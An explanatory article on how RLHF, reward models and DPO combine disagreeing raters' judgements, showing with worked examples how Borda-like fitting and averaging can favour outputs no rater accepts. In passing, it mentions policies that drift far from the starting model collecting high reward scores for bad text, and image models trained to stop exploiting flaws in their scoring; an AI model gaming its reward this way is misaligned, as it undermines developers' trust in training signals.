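# Mean-seeking and majority-seeking in models trained on human preferences: how combining raters' judgements can produce outputs no rater endorses

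## How raters' judgements become a training target

Developers train language models partly on the judgements of raters, also called annotators, who assess what the models write. Raters often disagree, and the usual training methods settle the disagreement by some form of averaging or voting. A method is mean-seeking if it chooses the output or value that is best on average across raters. It is majority-seeking if it chooses what more than half of the raters prefer, either between whole responses or one feature at a time. Both kinds of method can produce an output that no rater would endorse, even when every rater has judged carefully.

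The standard way to train a language model on raters' judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model, which gives each response a single number predicting how much people prefer it, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) places RLHF within post-training, the stages that follow a model's first training on large amounts of text. Post-training also includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Developers use RLHF and related methods for what those two don't cover, mostly style and other qualities that are hard to write down as a rule. Other models now supply some of the preference judgements in place of people. The proportions at the leading laboratories are not public, though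 Lambert reports that these laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### From a choice between two responses to a policy

The process starts with a prompt and two responses, usually sampled from the model the developer wants to improve. A rater picks the better response. Some interfaces also let the rater indicate how strong the preference is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers have commonly reduced this rating to a simple choice between the two responses before training. Because the choice is relative, it doesn't show whether both responses were good or both were wrong.

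*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an early project, in which OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and collected rankings on some 33,000 prompts. A contractor ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one person. Where it could measure agreement, the contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time.

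The developer then pools the raters' choices. Each record contains a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but usually nothing about the rater. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this missing information "hidden context", meaning information that affected the judgement but is not an input to the reward model.

To get from choices to scores, developers need a formula that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

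P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the two responses, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for y, and exp is the exponential function. The left-hand side is the chance that a rater prefers y to y′. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, and is 50 per cent if they are equal, 73 per cent if y leads by one point, and 95 per cent if y leads by three. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the scores, since adding ten points to every score would not change the predicted choices.

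Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until the formula gives the recorded choices the highest possible probability. If the only data are 100 raters' choices between two responses, and 60 chose y, the best fit is the score difference at which the formula returns 0.6, which is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. A real reward model is a neural network, typically a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a number, so it also scores responses no rater has seen.

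The last step changes the language model itself. For this purpose it is convenient to treat the model as a policy, that is, a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt. Training raises the policy's average score but subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only for responses resembling those it learned from, and a policy that wanders too far can collect high scores for bad text. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that applies the theory of voting to this process, give the policy that strikes the best balance:

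π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

The new probability of response y, π(y | x), is its starting probability π₀(y | x) times the exponential of β times its reward, divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities for the prompt add up to one. A larger β makes training push harder towards high scores, because the penalty for drift has weight 1/β. Actual training only approximates this solution.

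Under this formula, the trained policy can favour the majority's preferred response much more strongly than the raters did. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to produce either response in the pair that split the raters 60 to 40. With β at 1, the trained policy produces them in the same 60 to 40 proportion as the raters' votes. With β at 10, the proportion is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the less popular response almost disappears. Halpern and colleagues conclude more generally that errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the policy.

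Some methods skip the separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived by turning the policy formula around. If the best policy follows from the rewards, then the rewards can be read back from the policy:

r(x, y) = (1/β) × ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + (1/β) × ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's. The developer can put the remaining difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and fit the language model to the comparisons in a single step. (Rafailov and colleagues write β for the weight of the penalty, the reciprocal of the β used above.) DPO is simpler and cheaper to run, but it uses what Lambert calls "literally the same data". Liu and colleagues add that it also keeps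 the assumptions of one score per response and the Bradley–Terry link between scores and choices. DPO therefore cannot recover information lost when raters' judgements are pooled.

### Disagreement as noise, and disagreement as difference

The Bradley–Terry formula allows for disagreement, but only as chance variation around a score that is the same for everybody. For example, a response with a one-point lead still loses about a quarter of its comparisons. Liu and colleagues state the assumption as all annotators sharing a single preference mechanism, so that it makes no difference who supplied a label. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe it as the assumption that human choices reflect one true reward function, with some noise.

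Pooling raters' judgements makes sense for some tasks, because raters get tired and misread things, and pooling cancels some of the resulting errors. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters comparing summaries agreed with each other 72 per cent of the time. On the comparisons that enough of them had judged, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that for pooling to work, raters need a common understanding of what they are judging, stable views, and an interface that does not distort those views. They think many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response meet these conditions.

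Raters can also disagree without either of them making a mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too wordy. In such cases there may be no single correct preference to recover. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that even the word "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to a second, and actionable to a third. They would address this ambiguity with better instructions, but they also warn against assuming that every label reflects a considered view. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Real datasets therefore contain both rater error and real differences in preference, in proportions that are hard to establish.

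Pooled choices do not show whether raters share a weak preference or disagree with one another. Suppose that 60 per cent of the recorded choices favour a short answer over a long one. Every rater might lean slightly towards the short answer and pick it six times in ten, or 60 per cent of raters might always want the short answer and 40 per cent always want the long one. Both cases produce the same pooled data, and so the same fitted scores and trained policy. A model that nearly always answers briefly suits all the raters tolerably well in the first case, but in the second each short answer disappoints 40 per cent of them.

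Recent work still treats disagreement between raters as noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that noise rates in public preference datasets range from slight to nearly 50 per cent, and treats the conflicting labels as a fault that better training should overcome. That description seems doubtful at the top of the range, because a dataset in which half the labels are errors about a shared taste would look just like one in which two equal groups have opposite preferences.

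When raters want different things, collecting more comparisons cannot bring the score closer to a shared taste. Fitting the score instead becomes a way of deciding between the raters' preferences. Halpern and colleagues make this point and show that, under ideal conditions, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda score, the chance that a random rater prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative. Developers who first replace the raters' choices on each pair with the majority's choice apply a different rule. Few developers would say they had chosen either rule, although the InstructGPT paper conceded that where labellers disagree, aligning to their average preference "may not be desirable".

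### Three meanings of "no rater would endorse it"

The complaint that a trained model gives answers nobody wants can mean several things, some much more serious than others. To see the differences, suppose four friends must order one dish to share. Two want curry and two want pizza, and their full preferences are as follows.

| | The two who want curry | The two who want pizza |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | curry | pizza |
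| Also happy to eat | falafel | falafel |
| Would rather not eat | curry pizza | curry pizza |
| Last choice | pizza | curry |

If they order falafel, nobody gets their first choice. This is the weakest sense in which no one endorses an outcome, and it is often harmless. All four eat something they like, and a good compromise is usually nobody's first choice. Language models produce many such compromises, and showing that an answer was no rater's favourite is not enough to show that anything went wrong.

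Suppose instead that the falafel shop is closed and they settle on curry pizza, which is outside everyone's acceptable set. A rater's acceptable set consists of the outputs the rater would approve for a given prompt, regardless of the alternatives. It may contain one response, several, or none. Asking raters to pick the better of two responses doesn't measure this set, because they may dislike both. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 participants in Malaysia judged three responses to each prompt separately, and could accept all, some or none of them. They accepted 625 of the 963 responses, nearly two out of three, which suggests that acceptable sets are often large enough to include a compromise.

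Curry pizza is a worse result than falafel because it leaves all four dissatisfied, whereas plain curry would have pleased two. Someone could still defend curry pizza on the grounds that it treats the two pairs alike and spares each pair its last choice. With the falafel shop closed, there is also nothing that all four would prefer.

That defence fails if the falafel shop is open, because all four prefer falafel to curry pizza. Curry pizza is then Pareto-dominated, meaning there is another available response that every rater prefers. Falafel comes out ahead under any theory of fairness, whether we give extra weight to the curry lovers or the pizza lovers, or consider only whoever is worst off. Raters can all be mistaken, for instance when they all prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy correct one. But if their judgements are the only evidence a training method uses, there are no grounds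 for overruling them when they all agree.

The last two faults can occur separately. Whether a response is acceptable depends on the response and the rater, while whether it is Pareto-dominated also depends on the available alternatives, which is why the falafel shop's opening hours mattered. If the shop is closed, curry pizza is unacceptable to everyone but not dominated. Falafel that arrives an hour late might be acceptable to everyone but dominated by the same falafel delivered on time. A Pareto-dominated response is never anyone's first choice, but many responses that are nobody's first choice are not dominated.

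This differs from the more familiar failure in which a majority gets what it wants and a minority does not. If three of the friends wanted curry and one wanted pizza, ordering curry would leave one person hungry, but the other three would fully endorse it. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a company trains an assistant to help school students in the United States with college admissions, and most of the students who give feedback come from high-income families. These students prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. The majority gains slightly, and the students who needed the grant lose a great deal. This failure is serious, but it arises because the two groups' interests conflict, and the majority still gets what it prefers. Giving more weight to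 the low-income students' judgements could reverse the outcome, though it would leave the others somewhat worse off.

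## Averaging the answers themselves

The friends who ordered curry pizza mixed two dishes. Some training methods do much the same with numbers, taking the values that different people want and producing the average. This is the simplest form of mean-seeking. It usually results from a standard choice in machine learning, which is to penalise a model by the square of the distance between its output and each recorded answer. Suppose people have given various answers t to the same input, and the mean of those answers is m. For any output a,

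average of (a − t)² = (a − m)² + average of (t − m)²

because deviations from a mean cancel out. The last term does not depend on a, so the penalty is smallest when a = m.

Statisticians call m the conditional mean because it is the mean of the answers to one particular input. The last term is the variance of the answers, which training cannot reduce. Bishop (1994) points out in *Mixture Density Networks* that a model fitted this way cannot distinguish a single cluster of answers from any other arrangement with the same mean and variance, such as two opposed camps.

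### When the average of correct answers is wrong

Bishop's main observation was that the average of several correct answers need not be correct. His example was a robot arm with two links, 0.8 and 0.2 units long. A neural network had to supply the joint angles that would bring the hand to a given point. The arm can reach many points with its elbow either up or down. But the two elbow angles always average to 180 degrees, which straightens the arm and makes the hand overshoot to the outer edge of its reach. After training on 1,000 random examples with squared error, the best network missed its targets by 0.0578 units (root mean square), or nearly 6 per cent of the arm's full length. The misses were largest where both elbow positions were possible.

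Bishop replaced the single output with a mixture density network, which gives several candidate answers, each with a probability and a spread. With two candidates, the error fell to 0.0053.

Ghahramani (1994), in *Solving inverse problems using an EM approach to density estimation*, described the problem geometrically. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. If the correct answers form a set that is not convex, the least-squares answer may fall outside it. Ghahramani tested this on a three-jointed arm 2.5 units long, fitting one statistical model to the data and reading answers from it in three ways. Averaging all the solutions gave an error of 1.128, drawing one solution at random gave 0.247, and choosing the most likely cluster and averaging only within it gave 0.134. The fitted model was the same each time, so the large error came from averaging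 across clusters, whereas averaging within a cluster reduced the error.

### Unacceptable to everyone, or worse for everyone

Raters' preferences can form separate clusters too. Suppose half the raters want an answer of 30 words and accept 15 to 45, while the other half want 90 and accept 75 to 105. The mean of their ideal lengths is 60 words, which no rater accepts. It still has the lowest mean squared error, at 900, compared with 1,800 for an answer of 30 or 90 words, even though either of those would satisfy half the raters.

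The outcome depends on how far apart the groups are and how large each one is. If the groups had wanted 50 and 70 words, 60 would have suited everybody. With ideals of 30 and 90, the mean falls in the range neither group accepts only if the smaller group makes up more than a quarter of the raters. If four raters in five want 30 words, the mean is 42, which gives the more familiar result of satisfying only the majority.

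The 60-word answer is not Pareto-dominated if each rater prefers lengths nearer their own ideal. Any shorter answer is worse for the raters who want 90 words, and any longer answer is worse for those who want 30.

Now suppose a user asks how to taper off a prescribed drug. Half the raters want a full answer, and half want a plain refusal that sends the user to a doctor. All of them think the worst response is a half-answer, which encourages the user to start but leaves out the schedule. Their rankings are:

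| | Raters who want a full answer | Raters who want a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| First | full answer | refusal |
| Second | refusal | full answer |
| Last | half-answer | half-answer |

On a scale of detail from 0 (the refusal) to 1 (the full answer), the raters' ideals average 0.5, the half-answer. Every rater prefers both the full answer and the refusal to the half-answer, so it is Pareto-dominated.

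The two examples differ in whether preferences are single-peaked on the scale being averaged, meaning that each rater has one best point and likes responses less the further they lie from it in either direction. When preferences are single-peaked, every point between the lowest and highest ideals is undominated, for the same reason as the 60-word answer, and the mean always lies between them. The raters in the drug example break this condition because their satisfaction first falls and then rises as the answer becomes fuller. Listing the responses in a different order (full answer, refusal, half-answer) would make the same rankings single-peaked, but the average, a half-answer, would still be dominated because it would then lie outside the range of the ideals.

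When responses differ in several features, such as length and formality, each response can be represented as a point, with one axis per feature, and each rater has an ideal point. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a survey, calls preferences Euclidean if everyone prefers whichever option is closer to their ideal point. The convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the ideal points, takes the place of the range between the lowest and highest ideals. For three raters and two features, it is usually a triangle.

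With Euclidean preferences, no point in the hull is dominated. If every rater preferred some rival to a point in the hull, all the ideal points would lie on the rival's side of the line halfway between the two. The whole hull would then lie on that side too, including the original point, which is impossible. The mean of the ideal points is always in the hull, so no other response is better for everyone, even though the mean may be unacceptable to everyone.

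This guarantee can fail if raters weight the features differently. In the University of Pittsburgh's *Lecture 4 Spatial Model*, equally good points form circles for voters who weight both dimensions equally, but real raters may not. Suppose one rater wants 30 casual words and cares mainly about length, while another wants 90 formal words and cares mainly about tone. The average is 60 words in a half-formal tone, but both raters would prefer 30 formal words, which gives each of them the feature they care about most. If displeasure grows with squared distance, and the gap between the two ideals counts as one unit on each feature, both have this preference when each gives their favoured feature more than three times the weight of the other. The average is then dominated even though both raters are single-peaked on each feature.

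### Where training averages answers

Developers who collect numerical ratings often train models on the averages. For *HelpSteer2*, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people rate each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other attributes, then trained reward models on the ratings with squared error. For a companion dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked raters to compare two responses on a scale from −3 to 3 that had no zero, so raters had to choose a side. The researchers kept the three most similar ratings for each pair, averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. Ratings of −1, −1 and 1 therefore became 0, a rating that no rater could have given.

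The researchers dropped these zeros, which made up 22 per cent of the data, and the 10 per cent of pairs on which even the three closest ratings were more than two points apart. This filtering removes many meaningless averages, but also many cases in which raters want different things. The *HelpSteer2* paper acknowledges that differences between raters can reflect individual preferences as well as misunderstandings of the task.

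Averaging ratings of responses is safer than averaging the responses themselves. If every rater scores the full answer above the half-answer, the full answer also has the higher mean, so the half-answer cannot win as long as the same raters score both and the reward model reproduces the means accurately. But a response that nobody accepts can still win. If raters accept only answers they rate 3 or higher, a 60-word answer that everybody rates 2 still beats a 30-word answer that half of them rate 3 and the rest rate 0, because the 30-word answer's mean is only 1.5.

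In robotics, models often average the answers themselves, because an action is a set of continuous numbers and many robots learn by imitating human demonstrations. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a cup that one person picks up by the handle and another by the rim, where averaging the two actions can produce an invalid grasp. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) raises the same concern about self-driving cars that learn from drivers who made different choices in similar situations.

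In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained with squared error never succeeded in four simulated navigation tasks with between 2 and 16 valid routes, because it followed the invalid average route. It also never succeeded when a real surgical robot had to grasp tissue that demonstrators had grasped in two different ways. Another model, which had collapsed during training onto one of those two grasps, succeeded 85 per cent of the time. It had lost the other grasp but still reproduced one that a demonstrator had used.

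Such clusters may be less common than these examples suggest. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared squared-error models with models that can represent several clusters, on 28 robotics benchmarks. With the same network designs, the two performed about equally well on most tasks. On three tasks, the researchers also tested a model that can represent several clusters by replacing its randomly drawn action with the mean of 64 draws. Success fell only from 97 to 95 per cent on one task, from 99 to 97 on another and from 80 to 76 on the hardest. The actions formed a single cluster even in situations that seemed to allow two. Datres and colleagues likewise estimated an average of only 1.0 to 1.2 clusters per situation in standard benchmarks. Averaging therefore does serious harm only where the answers form separate clusters, which people have to check in the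 data.

Developers sometimes average whole models. *Rewarded soups* (2023) proposed fine-tuning models on different rewards and then interpolating between their weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes an equal average of two versions of an image generator, one trained with rewards meant to stop it from exploiting flaws in its scoring and the other trained without them.

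Averaging weights is not the same as averaging outputs, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), averaging weights works because models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to stay in one region of low error, so models with weights between theirs also have low error. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) reports that blends of two motion models, one tuned to be adversarial and the other to be realistic, earned rewards close to or above the weighted average of the original models' rewards. This is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that raters would accept a blend. If each of two groups scores its own model 10 and the other group's model 0, a blend that both groups score 6 beats the average of 5, but neither group may approve of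 it.

### Why RLHF does not blend texts

A language model trained with RLHF writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) after another, and training changes the probabilities of those choices. Averaging is much less harmful here because it applies to the probabilities, not to the texts themselves. Bishop showed that if the answers are categories, coded as 1 for the right category and 0 for the others, the conditional mean is the probability of each category. If half the example answers to a question begin with "Yes" and half with "No", a model that fits them well will begin with "Yes" half the time and then continue from that word. Similarly, fine-tuning on an even mix of 30-word and 90-word answers should produce a model that sometimes writes 30 words and sometimes 90.

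Researchers do call some language-model training "mean-seeking", but they are usually referring to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It has two directions. If P is the target distribution and Q is the model's,

forward KL = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

reverse KL = Σ Q(x) ln[Q(x)/P(x)]

Forward KL is large if the model gives little probability to something common in the target, so minimising it pushes the model to cover everything. Reverse KL is large if the model often produces something rare in the target, so a model can keep it fairly low by staying within one cluster and ignoring the rest. *KDFP* (2026), a paper on training small models to imitate larger ones, calls the first behaviour mean-seeking and the second mode-seeking, a mode being a peak in the distribution. *Identify, Isolate, and Purge* (2025) warns that forward KL can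 lead a model to give probability to the empty regions between modes.

Suppose the target is an even mix of two clusters of answers, one around 30 words long and the other around 90, each with a standard deviation of 5 words. Suppose also that the model can represent only a single bell curve. Minimising forward KL centres the curve on 60 words with a standard deviation of about 30, which puts about 38 per cent of its probability between 45 and 75 words, where the target has almost none. Minimising reverse KL places a narrow curve on one of the two clusters.

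This contrast arises because a single bell curve cannot have two separate peaks. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show that a flexible enough model can match both clusters whether it minimises forward or reverse KL, and they count large language models as flexible enough. Lambert associates supervised fine-tuning with forward KL and reinforcement learning with reverse KL, but by this argument the direction of KL alone does not determine whether a model keeps both kinds of answer.

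In RLHF, the shape of the target matters more. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the usual training objective amounts to minimising reverse KL towards the policy defined by the earlier formula. Two responses with equal scores keep their starting proportions. But if two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by only 0.1, a penalty weight of 0.001 (a β of 1,000 in that formula), which the researchers describe as commonly used, makes the better-scoring response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

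The same formula shows when a compromise text can appear. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write 30, 60 or 90 words, and β is 5. If the 30-word and 90-word answers each score 1 and the 60-word answer scores 0, the trained policy writes 60 words about once in 300 responses. If the 60-word answer scores 1.5 instead, the policy writes it 86 per cent of the time. A compromise therefore becomes the most common output only if the starting model might already write it and it scores well. Its score depends on how the reward model combines conflicting comparisons.

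## Fitting one score to pooled comparisons

A reward model's fitted scores rank responses by their Borda scores (how often raters prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative) under two idealized conditions. Raters must supply unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs of candidate responses, and the model must be able to give each response any score without affecting the others. The result holds even if raters disagree and their choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

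### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda order

Suppose raters compare several responses to one prompt, each pair equally often. Write p(y, z) for the share of raters who prefer y to z, and σ(t) for the logistic function 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), so that the Bradley–Terry chance of y beating z is σ(r(y) − r(z)). The best fit minimises the loss

L(r) = −Σ p(y, z) × ln σ(r(y) − r(z))

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses. The slope of ln σ(t) is 1 − σ(t). Collecting the terms in which y wins and those in which it loses gives the slope of the loss as r(y) changes:

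slope for y = Σ [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z)], summed over every other response z

The loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so the best fit is the point at which all these slopes are zero. There, for every response y,

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ p(y, z)

The right-hand side is y's actual number of wins if we compare it once with every other response and count being preferred by 60 per cent of raters as 0.6 of a win. The left-hand side is the number of wins the model predicts. The fitted model can therefore get individual comparisons badly wrong, as long as it gets every response's total right.

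It remains to show that more wins mean a higher score. Add σ(0), which is one half, to both sides, as if each response also met itself and tied. The left-hand side is now f(r(y)), where

f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(z)), summed over all responses z

This function is the same for every response, and it rises with t because each of its terms does. So y has a higher score than x exactly when y has more wins than x. Dividing y's wins by the number of its opponents gives its Borda score, which completes the proof.

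A best fit may not exist. If a response never wins, lowering its score always improves the fit, so the score falls without limit. According to *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026), there is a unique solution, apart from the arbitrary overall level of the scores, if the comparisons are strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any response to any other. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a small penalty on the squares of the scores. The penalty adds a term to f that also rises with t, so the order stays the same.

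The result is much older than language models. *Extreme Score Distributions in Countable-Outcome Round-Robin Tournaments of Equally Strong Players* (2026) recounts that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley-Terry model in 1929, before Bradley and Terry, and applied it to the New York chess tournament of 1924. If all teams in a sport play each other equally often, the fitted strengths rank them by their win-loss records, which *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls a "familiar result".

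Halpern and colleagues trace the equality between predicted and actual wins to Zermelo's paper. Bradley and Terry (1952) and Ford (1957) rediscovered it, and others later restated it, all assuming that the model correctly described the contests. Anderson and colleagues (2009) linked Zermelo's method to Borda voting in a form close to the modern theorem, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF. Their version matters when raters disagree, because pooled choices from opposed groups generally do not fit any single set of Bradley–Terry scores.

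Halpern and colleagues also relax the condition that all pairs come up equally often. If developers draw both responses in each pair independently from the same source, the theorem still holds, but frequently drawn opponents count for more in the Borda score. If raters see one response mainly against weak opponents and another mainly against strong ones, the totals are no longer comparable and the order can change.

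DPO also follows the Borda rule. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that with enough data, the higher a response's Borda score, the higher the ratio of its probability after DPO to its starting probability. The same is true of the RLHF policy formula. A response with a low score can remain common if the starting model wrote it very often.

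### A winner that nobody accepts

Suppose a user shares a poem and asks for feedback. The candidates are a frank critique (A), warm encouragement (B), a vague mixture of the two (C), and a padded version of the same mixture (D). Half the raters think only the critique is acceptable, and the other half accept only the encouragement. Their rankings are:

| | Raters who want a critique | Raters who want encouragement |
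|---|---|---|
| First | A, critique | B, encouragement |
| Second | C, vague mixture | C, vague mixture |
| Third | D, padded mixture | D, padded mixture |
| Last | B, encouragement | A, critique |

The next table shows the share of raters who prefer each row's response to each column's. The Borda score is the row's average.

| | A | B | C | D | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
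| B | 1/2 | – | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | 1 | 2/3 |
| D | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | – | 1/3 |

C has the highest Borda score, although no rater accepts it. To find the fitted rewards, set the scores of A and B, which are equal by symmetry, to 0. Symmetry also puts C and D at equal distances above and below them, at s and −s. C has two wins in total (a half against A, a half against B and one against D), so the fit requires

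2σ(s) + σ(2s) = 2

Substituting w = exp(s) gives w³ − w² − 2 = 0, whose only real solution is about 1.696. The reward is therefore about 0.53 for C, 0 for A and B, and −0.53 for D.

With these rewards, the model predicts that C beats each of A and B 63 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 50, and beats D 74 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 100. The predictions add up to the correct total, but each one is wrong. Because raters unanimously prefer C to D, the model also rates C above A and B, although C only ties with them.

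Training then amplifies this advantage. If the starting model writes all four responses equally often, the policy formula gives these probabilities:

| | Start | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, critique | 25% | 23% | 6% |
| B, encouragement | 25% | 23% | 6% |
| C, vague mixture | 25% | 40% | 87% |
| D, padded mixture | 25% | 14% | 0.4% |

Before training, each rater accepted one answer in four. After training with β at 5, each accepts about one in sixteen, so by this measure training made the model worse for every rater. A model that always wrote the critique would satisfy half the raters, and one that chose between A and B at random would give each rater an acceptable answer half the time.

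C isn't Pareto-dominated, however. Raters rank only A and B above it. Half of them prefer C to A, and half prefer C to B. As with the curry pizza, the problem is that nobody accepts the winner.

### How the other candidates decide the winner

C's lead comes entirely from D, which is a slightly worse version of C. Every rater who compares the two prefers C. Without D, A, B and C would tie, each winning half their comparisons. Nobody wanted D, and removing it would not change any rater's opinion of the other three.

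The critique can gain in the same way. If we put D back and add two clumsier paraphrases of A, which both groups rank just below A, the raters who want a critique rank A and its paraphrases first, second and third, while the others rank them fourth, fifth and sixth. A always beats its paraphrases and ties with the rest, so its Borda score rises to 0.7. C still always beats D, but that is now only one of its five matchups, so its score falls to 0.6 and A wins. With only one paraphrase, A and C would have tied at 0.625.

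The pattern is easier to see if we also compare each response with itself and count that as a tie, as in the proof. In this example, the score of A, B or C is then one half, plus half the share of candidates that are inferior versions of it, so the response with the most inferior versions in the sample wins. Developers usually sample candidates from the model they are training, so what that model tends to write can influence which side wins. If it writes many vague replies of uneven quality and only one good critique, the best vague reply gets the highest score.

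More data would not fix this, because the scores above already assume unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which two equal-sized groups have opposite preferences between two responses. The two responses are almost tied, and increasing a third response's share of the sampled candidates from 2 to 4 per cent reverses their order.

To see how often such reversals might occur with real opinions, they took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys and treated the possible answers as candidates. They used the survey data to estimate how much each group of respondents valued each answer. Changing how often each answer appeared as a candidate could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions, or 20 per cent, and the top answer for 136. In half the cases where the ranking could change, shifting less than 23 per cent of the sampling probability from some answers to others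 was enough. These figures show how sensitive the rule can be. They don't measure how often developers' actual samples change a winner, because the candidates were survey options rather than chatbot replies and the researchers searched for changes that would have an effect.

### Near-duplicates

This sensitivity matters in practice because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that adding even an exact copy can change the winner. In their example, 40 per cent of raters rank three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, 30 per cent rank them Z, X, Y, and 30 per cent Y, Z, X. With occasional mistakes by the raters, X beats Y in 64 per cent of comparisons, Y beats Z in 64 per cent, and Z beats X in 55 per cent.

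At first X leads with 1.59 wins to Y's 1.50 and Z's 1.41, counting each response's tie with itself as half a win. Adding a copy of Z to the candidates puts Y ahead, with 2.14 wins to X's 2.04, because Y usually beats Z while X usually loses to it. Z stays behind both.

Developers can merge exact copies before fitting, but there is no obvious threshold for how similar two texts must be to count as the same answer. Procaccia and colleagues therefore propose representing responses as points in a space, with similar texts close together, and weighting each response by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response. In the fit, each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. Near-copies split the region that one of them would have alone, so together they have about as much influence as a single response.

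They prove that with these weights, adding a copy changes the existing scores by an arbitrarily small amount if the copy is close enough. The standard fit has no such guarantee. The reweighted fit still follows a Borda rule, but it weights opponents by how much of the space they represent rather than by how often the developer sampled them.

Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on descriptions of Paris written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The model also played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions of romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but descriptions of art overtook them when the researchers added near-copies. The averages barely changed with the weighted fit. The researchers built the example to show the problem and say it doesn't indicate how common the problem is in practice.

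Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee also depends on how developers measure similarity. A poor measure would treat two political arguments as copies if they used nearly the same words but reached opposite conclusions.

The proof also assumes that win rates vary smoothly, so raters choose almost at random between two nearly identical texts. This assumption fails in the poem example, where raters reliably notice small flaws. Suppose the weighting gave a third of the total to each of three groups, split equally within each group: the critique and its two paraphrases, the encouragement, and the two mixtures. A would still beat C, by 0.61 to 0.58, because A would still win every comparison with its paraphrases. Reweighting reduces the advantage a text gains from having inferior versions of itself in the sample, but does not remove it.

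Copies can also help for a different reason when data are limited. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies public leaderboards that rank whole AI models from users' votes on pairs of answers. Even if all voters share the same preferences, a company can gain by entering the same model twice, because each entry gets its own random set of votes and so has its own chance of a lucky result. This advantage disappears as votes accumulate, while the advantage in the examples above remains because it comes from disagreement among the raters.

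### Is the compromise a good choice?

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda scoring as rewarding broad acceptability over intense support from one group. A response that every rater ranks fairly high can beat one that half the raters love and half hate. Many people would think this fair when a model must give everyone the same answer.

Suppose the raters in the poem example keep the same rankings, but the first group would accept either the critique or the vague mixture, and the second either the encouragement or the mixture. The Borda scores, rewards and trained policy stay the same because the rankings do. But C now satisfies every rater, while A and B each satisfy only half, so C is the sensible choice. This case is plausible, given how many responses the participants in *Hidden Consensus* accepted.

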